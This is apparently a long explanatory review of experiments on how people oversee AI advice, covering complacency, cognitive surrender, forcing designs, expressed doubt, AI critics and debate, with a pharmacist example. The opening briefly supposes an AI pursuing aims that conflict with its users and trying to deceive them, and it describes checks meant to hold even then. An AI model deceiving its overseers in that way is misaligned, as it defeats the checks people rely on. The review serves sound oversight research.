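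Conflicting aims aren't unique to AI. A brilliant financial adviser may still recommend the fund that pays the highest commission. Clients can ask how the adviser earns money, but a pharmacist using an AI may have no comparable way to find out what its training has led it to pursue. Ordinary mistakes could still be far more common than errors caused by conflicting aims, but she can't tell from a low overall error rate which kind she faces.

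Checks that work regardless of the AI's aims are especially valuable. The Lean community ran its checking programs on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. The result would have been just as trustworthy if the AI had been trying to deceive people. Where no such checker exists, a hospital can review prescriptions at random, so that the AI can't predict which ones staff will examine. It can also compare patients' outcomes with the AI's predictions, or ask for a second opinion, though another AI from the same developer may recommend the same drug.

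## Do people stop checking an AI they believe is better than they are?

People tend to check an AI less when they have reason to think it is right, but in experiments they rarely stop altogether. They also accept many wrong answers that they could catch with a few seconds' thought. Wanting to save effort explains much of this at least as well as admiration for the AI does.

### Complacency before chatbots

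Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and machine operators long before chatbots existed. They call it *complacency* when people monitor a system less well after automation has taken over part of the work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for an operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not get rid of it.

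People also monitor automation less well when its reliability stays constant than when it varies. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* tries to explain this and other standard findings with a computer simulation of an operator.

Like automation bias, complacency doesn't require a high opinion of the machine. It can also be reasonable if the machine has a long record of being right. So if people check a system less, that doesn't by itself show that they are in awe of it, or even that they are making a mistake.

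### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each, paying their usual rates plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on the applicants' likely mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right.

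Recruiters had to click a button to see each section of an application, such as the applicant's education, and the website counted their clicks. Opening a section could reveal that the AI was wrong, so the clicks are a direct record of how much recruiters checked the AI.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time, and told them how accurate their AI was. The recruiters learned whether they were right on the first 12 applications, eight of which came with AI advice. The table covers the other 32, which came without feedback. The AI groups' figures are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

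| AI's accuracy | Decisions that followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent nearly as long as those with no AI. Most of the gap came from the weaker AI, which made recruiters take longer, perhaps because they were trying to work out why it disagreed with them.

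Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI clicked through about as much of each application as recruiters without any AI. They also overruled it about 15% of the time, almost always wrongly, so "falling asleep" is too strong a description of their behavior.

The evidence is thin for the experiment's better-known finding, that a better AI led to worse decisions. Recruiters with the weaker AI were correct one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision by combining its correctness with the recruiter's confidence in it, from 1 for a confident mistake to 10 for a confident correct decision. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the analysis.

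Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. But with the nearly perfect AI, their accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua explains that experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which helped when the AI made mistakes and hurt when it didn't.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice. Overruling it lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so their main problem was arguably too little deference. Collins also notes that the two groups' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording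 could have affected recruiters more than the numbers did. Collins doubts that the difference in decisions would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

Popular accounts have exaggerated the result. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, claims that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's estimates, the recruiters with the better AI did slightly better, though that difference could be chance too.

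The 53% in the table is also oddly low. Recruiters who ignored the 75%-accurate AI and were right 72% of the time would have agreed with it in about 61% of cases, if their errors were independent of its errors. Either these recruiters sometimes disagreed with the AI on purpose, or the figure measures something other than simple agreement.

### How a better AI could lead to worse decisions

The experimental evidence is weak, but the idea makes sense in theory. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 0.2 points for the effort of checking, which always reveals the right answer. Checking then earns a net 0.8 points. Accepting the AI's answer without checking earns 0.75 points on average if the AI is right 75% of the time, and 0.85 if it is right 85% of the time. The reviewer will therefore check the weaker AI and get every decision right, but accept the better AI's answers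 and get only 85% right.

Dell'Acqua's full model works in a similar way, except that the AI's predictions are more certain for some applicants than for others. If a check takes effort C, the reviewer checks an applicant only when the probability that the applicant is good enough lies between C and 1 − C. A more accurate AI leaves fewer applicants in that range. Joint accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the reviewer checks everyone, and when the AI never errs, but it is lower in between.

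The reviewer in this model is acting rationally, since 0.85 points is more than 0.8. The loss falls on the employer, who wants correct decisions and doesn't have to do the checking. A pharmacist may face the same conflict if an undetected error harms her much less than it harms the patient.

The model assumes that a check always finds the right answer. The recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI, so their checks were far less valuable than the model assumes. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that even with imperfect checks, a better AI would still lower joint accuracy over some range.

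### Cognitive surrender

Unlike the recruiters, people using a chatbot usually don't know how accurate it is, and they may follow it even when it is no better than they are. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result. The paper's three experiments and a small extra online sample included 1,372 people in total.

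Each participant tried seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions that bring a wrong answer quickly to mind. The best-known example asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants with AI access could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

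In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, 121 of them without AI. Those with AI consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table shows how often people answered correctly, including on questions where they could have consulted the AI but didn't.

| Condition | Correct answers |
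|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The 14-point fall is a better measure of the harm than the 80%. More than half of people's answers were wrong without AI, and the chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make, so many who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. If half of the chatbot's answers were right, people with access to it were correct about 51% of the time, slightly more than people without it.

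They could still have done much better, because the wrong answers were easy to test. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without AI. Their confidence did not fall reliably when they had received more wrong answers.

### What the 73% and 80% figures mean

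News reports have given two figures for how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, 73% and about 80%. The higher figure comes from the first experiment alone, while the 73% pools all the experiments, including one in which some participants received payment and feedback that made them more careful. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7% of the time.

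Both figures count only the questions on which a participant consulted the AI and it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on 53% of the questions it was set to get wrong, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions it was set to get wrong.

Neither figure measures checking directly. Shaw and Nave count a person as surrendering if they consulted the AI and then gave its wrong answer, which would include someone who worked through the problem and made the same mistake.

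### Deadlines, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The deadline made people worse at reasoning. On a question without AI, 33% of those with the deadline answered correctly, compared with 47% of those without it. But the deadline didn't clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed it 72% of the time with the deadline and 75% without it. The pooled data gave some evidence that people under time pressure were less likely to correct the AI successfully (p = 0.044).

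The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback together would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

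We can't tell whether the payment or the feedback caused the change. Payment gave people a reason to think, and feedback could show them that the AI was often wrong. People who got both still adopted 58% of its wrong answers.

Payment and feedback also helped people who weren't using AI, so the improvement looks less impressive. The table compares a question people answered without AI to questions where the AI was set to be wrong.

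| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was set to be wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

People with payment and feedback got more questions right both alone and with a faulty AI, but the gap between the two was no smaller than in the control group. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without AI.

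### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to choose an answer, but an overseer can often decline to judge, for example by telling a colleague that she doesn't know whether a dose is safe. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do this.

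Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film or the vehicle a character drives. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the AI would make up answers. Its answers were nearly always wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more cautious. In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

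| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth: AI on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth: AI advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

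Payment made people somewhat more cautious, but those with AI still declined far fewer questions than those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on people with AI, but it raised the share of questions declined by similar amounts with and without AI.

People with AI were also much more confident in their answers. In the third experiment's unpaid groups, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

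The mistakes cost people money. If the percentages in the table cover all six questions, paid participants with AI in the fourth experiment lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about half a cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't delegating sensibly, because the AI was unreliable. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat it. Under the payment rule, giving an answer was worthwhile if it had more than a 50% chance of being right. Someone who had found chatbots right more often than that could reasonably give the AI's answer, and in the unpaid groups a wrong answer carried no penalty. It would be more worrying if people stopped answering "I don't know" just as readily after learning that the AI often made up answers to such questions.

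In the experiments, people without payment answered about 27% of questions correctly on their own and 9% with AI, so the AI's advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right. Unlike participants in the usual advice-taking experiment, they could see the AI's answer before forming their own, which may help explain why they followed it so closely.

### Checking less while trusting too little

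Another large experiment seems to point the other way. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Before judging each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true, and they explained this to participants. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and greater accuracy also improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

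This experiment measured checking more directly than the chatbot experiments did. The researchers recorded how long people spent on each statement and whether they clicked a link to a Google search, and asked whether they had used any outside source. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They clicked the link for 36% of statements and reported using an outside source for 64%.

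People checked less when the AI gave a confident assessment. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a probability of 50%. In the second stage, when the AI gave a probability above 75%, people used outside sources about 11 percentage points less if they were shown its assessment than if they weren't. The reduction was only 3 points when the probability was between 25% and 75%.

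Yet people gave the AI's confident assessments too little weight. They would have been right more often if they had followed it whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. They did better than the AI when it was less sure, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a probability of 50%, which favored neither answer.

These findings are compatible because deciding how hard to check is different from deciding how much to trust what one finds. Suppose the AI gives a 90% probability that a statement is true, or odds of 9 to 1. A participant skips the Google search because the AI seems sure, but vaguely remembers something that suggests the statement is false. If that memory is weak evidence, favouring "false" by 2 to 1, the odds should fall to 4.5 to 1, and the participant should still answer "true". If the participant treats it as strong evidence, favouring "false" by 10 to 1, the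 odds become 9 to 10 and the participant answers "false", overruling the AI despite having checked too little to have a well-founded opinion.

Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of overconfidence was the main problem. Of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. They estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would raise it by only 0.1 points. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people combine evidence. Checking less did little damage to the quality of people's own information, except when the AI was confident that a statement was false.

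Similarly, participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed most of the answers they asked the AI for, but on nearly half of the questions they didn't consult it. When the AI was set to give correct answers, many lost marks by not asking.

People could lose more accuracy by underusing a better AI. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for the AI in the experiment. They predicted that people who saw Sol's assessments would be right 83.0% of the time, less often than Sol alone. The prediction assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. If they thought more highly of Sol, they might overrule it less but also check it less.

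### Do professionals behave differently?

Professionals and amateurs may make different mistakes when weighing an AI's evidence against their own. In earlier research, Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists judged the strength of their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI's far too little weight. On a scale where 1 is roughly the right weight, the radiologists gave their own evidence 0.87 and the AI's 0.26, while volunteer online fact-checkers gave their own 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

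These weights describe how people used information, not how much of it they looked for. The clicks recorded in Dell'Acqua's experiment are better evidence of how much professionals check, and they hardly changed with the AI's accuracy. But the recruiters worked for only an hour, had just practised with their AI and knew that accuracy affected their pay. An overseer who has approved hundreds of correct outputs and has other work waiting is in a situation much more like those that produce complacency. The experiment could therefore understate how much checking declines at work.

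Shaw and Nave mention research in which doctors who had used AI during endoscopies became worse at finding abnormalities without it. That could happen if they had been looking less carefully while the AI was on. But the research measured their skill, which could have declined for other reasons. Hospital pharmacy software could log whether a pharmacist opens the patient's record before approving a dose, much as Dell'Acqua's website did, but the log wouldn't show whether she had read it.

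### What makes people check less?

Part of the decline is a sensible response to reliability. A check is worth less when the AI is less likely to be wrong, and Agarwal and colleagues' participants knew how likely that was. Leaving aside the lottery, a perfect check was worth 17.5 cents when the AI gave a probability of 50% and less than 2 cents when it gave 95%, a drop of 90%. But people spent only about 40% less time even when the AI was certain. Some of that time went on reading the statement, so we can't calculate exactly how much they should have cut back, but they don't seem to have cut back too much.

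Shaw and Nave's results better fit the explanation that people were saving effort. Their chatbot wasn't reliable, and people could have checked many of its answers quickly. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were more likely to correct it. Payment and feedback made people more careful, so at least some of those who accepted wrong answers could have done better if they had tried.

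A fluent answer may also make people feel that they know something. This would explain why confidence rose so much in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, but people might equally have been confident because they believed AI knows a lot about films. Marcoccia and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of trust in the AI from the effects of fluency or of people seeing less downside to committing to an answer. They also didn't record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere. A direct test of fluency would give people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy wording.

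Believing that an AI is better than they are is probably part of why people stop checking it. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to adopt its wrong answers than to correct them. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so relying on the AI may have affected their ratings. The questionnaire also measured general trust in AI, which is different from thinking that an AI is better than oneself.

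The effect of payment suggests that people didn't follow the AI only because they thought it was better than they were. If that had been the main reason, paying them for accuracy should have made them use it at least as much. Instead, Marcoccia and colleagues' paid participants asked for its advice less often. In the third experiment they asked on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the payment, and in the fourth on 4.5, compared with 5.3. Some of them presumably doubted the AI but acted on their doubts only when mistakes cost money. The change was small, though, and most people kept asking.

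Dell'Acqua came closest to varying how superior an AI seemed, by telling recruiters that their AI was right 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time. Recruiters followed the more accurate AIs more often. But the accuracy claims were true and recruiters had practised with the AIs, so they may have been responding to good evidence rather than overestimating the AI.

None of these experiments measured awe or whether participants found the AI incomprehensible. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for either measure, because Tully and colleagues found that awe at AI and a high opinion of its abilities did not go together.

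## Which interface designs keep people checking?

If people skip checks partly to save effort, a different interface might change how often they check. Designers can change how likely users think an error is, make errors easier to find, or get users to think about a question before they see the AI's answer. Each approach has reduced overreliance in at least one experiment, but the gains are often modest, and users can offset some of them by rejecting correct answers.

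### Thinking before the answer appears

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people's mental shortcuts when they make a decision, so that they have to think. Doctors used it before AI, for example by following checklists or having to rule out an alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced it as a remedy for overreliance on AI. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

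The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and a further group had no AI. The analysis included 199 people. The table covers the questions where the AI was wrong.

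| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly chose | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points when people chose which ingredient to remove. When they had to choose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, the drop was only four points, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people using forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

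Across all questions, people removed the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, which offset most of the overall benefit of the 19-point gain when it was wrong. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five.

People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Participants who did better when the AI's suggestions were wrong tended to like and trust the system less, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings may pick ones that let users accept wrong suggestions.

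Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, these people's accuracy on the whole swap rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). The benefit may differ between the groups only when the task is hard.

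The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, but they would affect work differently. A pharmacist who waited 30 seconds for each of 200 prescriptions a day would lose 100 minutes. Asking for her judgement first also takes time, but it shows when she and the AI disagree, which is when checking is most useful.

Making a first judgement can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. Confidence could therefore lead people to keep a wrong first answer as well as a right one.

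### Forcing questions about longer work

An AI's output is now often a long document, and reviewers can't easily write their own version before reading it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. After reading the draft, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

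People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered what might go wrong accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the control group. Participants nevertheless found the question about what might go wrong more helpful.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions works best, but a further analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks seems to contradict this. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower in the assumptions group than in the control group. Faulty drafts also appeared easier to judge than sound ones, the reverse of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they resolve this, the experiment doesn't establish that either question is better than asking no question.

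*Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research suggesting that forcing can also make automation bias worse, and links this to "alert fatigue" among doctors, who stop responding to warnings when they get too many. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore sensibly recommends adding friction only at critical decision points, though it doesn't test the idea.

Users' behaviour might reveal some of the moments when an interface should prompt them to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study of 77 people working with an AI that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied most on the AI often skipped reading the task carefully and copied whole paragraphs of its output. An interface could ask a question when someone pastes a long passage unedited, but it is unknown whether that would help.

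### Expressing doubt

An AI that expresses doubt about an answer gives its user a reason to check that answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

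| | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants' accuracy improved by about nine points. Impersonal doubt produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. First-person doubt also seems to have encouraged some checking. Participants in that group said they searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. But no version of this unreliable AI made people more accurate than they were without it.

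Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so those answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest. In the first-person group, doubt raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, expressing doubt about it therefore changes average accuracy by 8.4p − 3.0(1 − p) percentage points, which is an improvement only when p is above 3.0/11.4, or about 26%.

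The equivalent threshold for impersonal doubt is about 43%, because this kind of doubt lowered users' accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. Both thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis of one set of questions. But they suggest that if an AI is right 95% of the time, expressing doubt about everything would make its users less accurate.

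Developers also have a commercial reason not to make an AI express doubt. People were less willing to use the AI that expressed doubt in the first person (2.91 out of 5) than the AI that expressed none (3.25).

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". The last two phrases mean nearly the same thing to most people, so an AI developer could change how much people rely on its system without changing how often the system is right.

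### Showing how confident the AI is

A numerical confidence rating is less ambiguous than a phrase, but it helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Calibration doesn't ensure that people use the numbers well. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw calibrated probabilities but still underused the AI's confident assessments.

AI systems' own confidence scores are often too high, even for wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested such scores with 192 people and eight medical questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw the same answers without scores.

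| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because most of the text had little or no shading and so looked reliable. The shading was also a poor guide to errors because it reflected how likely the AI was to choose each word. That likelihood can be low when two synonyms fit equally well and high when the statement is false.

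The diagram reduced checking, so it would have backfired in a hospital that installed it to encourage checking. People who saw it clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. Participants' accuracy barely changed, so the checks they skipped may not have helped much on such hard questions.

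### Sources and highlights

Links to sources make an AI's answers easier to check. In the experiment with the fictitious AI Theta, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, links led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Explanations led them to accept more of both, so links seem to protect better against errors.

Links to sources work only if people use them, and the students in Ouyang and Narechania's small study rarely did. Even people who look at a link may not open it. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it. A link that opens at the relevant sentence would be easier to check than a link to a 30-page guideline, and a quotation of that sentence beside the answer would be easier still.

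Highlighting can save time too, but it can also make an answer look better than it is. *HoT* (2025) describes a method for highlighting the facts in a question that support each part of an AI's reasoning. In a test with 63 students, each of whom judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, highlights made checking faster but also tended to make students believe an answer was right. Many wrong answers have some supporting facts, and highlighting those facts doesn't show what the reasoning left out. People already find such omissions the hardest errors to notice.

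### A second AI as critic

A second AI could look for errors itself instead of helping a person find them. The obvious risk is that the person then defers to this critic. Few experiments have tested critics in this role, but three related experiments suggest what might happen.

In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, with advice from an AI model. Some also saw a language model's analysis of the case. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether it appeared all at once or in stages. It wasn't designed only to criticize the advice, and an analysis that was might have had more effect.

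*Personalized to Persuade* shows how strongly a hostile critic can sway people. In the experiment, 407 people read experts' recommended risk budget for a fictional flood-barrier project, then talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% then rejected it, depending on the assistant's style, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed their minds. The scenario had no right answer, so those who switched weren't necessarily mistaken. Nobody heard the same arguments from a person, so people may have responded to the arguments rather than to the AI.

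An AI that argues for only one side can lead people away from the right answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after talking to an AI consultant that defended one answer. When the consultant disagreed with their initial view, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people who had started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A pharmacist could similarly reject a correct dose after an AI critic argues persuasively against it.

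### Two AIs on opposite sides

In *AI debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the person would have missed. The person can't simply defer to the AI, because the systems disagree. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate led to more accurate judgements than a single AI consultant did, especially among people with mainstream views.

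*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each made three short contributions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

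This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only confused people into guessing. The consultant group began ten points higher, which also makes the two changes hard to compare. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultant group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

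Combining several people's judgements after a debate looks more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Confidence helped identify correct judgements. Those made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. A hospital could act on confident verdicts and order further tests in other cases.

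Whether debate helps may depend on what the judge can see. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments found clearer benefits when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A pharmacist who can open the patient's record might learn more from it than from a debate about it.

### Warmth, tone and warnings

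*Personalized to Persuade* tested whether people trust a friendly AI more than a plain one by varying the style of the assistant that criticised the budget. A warm version greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. A contextualised version explained its points with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. Some people got both features, and others got neither.

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth and contextualisation, each on its own, reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about seven points on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. The design did not detectably change how many people switched their decision, and neither feature changed how much people trusted the assistant.

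The researchers suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk. People rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment didn't test a truly cold one. It gives no reason to think that removing emojis and compliments from a medical AI would make pharmacists more careful, though removing them may be in good taste.

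First-person wording also has a benefit and a possible risk. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI that expressed doubt in the first person made people more accurate, and they did not rate it as more human-like. But a developer could also use the first person to express unjustified confidence, which the researchers warn might increase overreliance.

General reminders that an AI can be wrong are already common. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* quotes the one under ChatGPT's input box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which statements about an AI's limitations reduced excessive trust, but observe that users often accept wrong answers despite such warnings. A permanent notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help a pharmacist choose which of 200 doses to check.

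### A screen for reviewing drug doses

In the earlier example, someone entered a slim patient's weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, so the AI recommends 770 milligrams instead of about 350. The table describes a screen that might help a pharmacist notice the error. Some parts of the screen have experimental support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole design.

| What the screen does | Evidence | Conjecture |
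|---|---|---|
| Asks for a rough dose before showing the AI's. The pharmacist, who has met the patient, enters 350 mg. | Forcing designs reduced overreliance on one of two choices in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. | It works for professionals and keeps working after months of use. |
| Shows the AI's inputs and calculation: 5 mg × 154 kg = 770 mg. | Explanations reduced overreliance in some maze tasks, where they could make checking easier. | A busy pharmacist notices the weight. |
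| Says "I'm not sure, but" when the AI has often been wrong in similar cases. | First-person doubt raised accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment. | The hospital has enough records to know when doubt is justified. |
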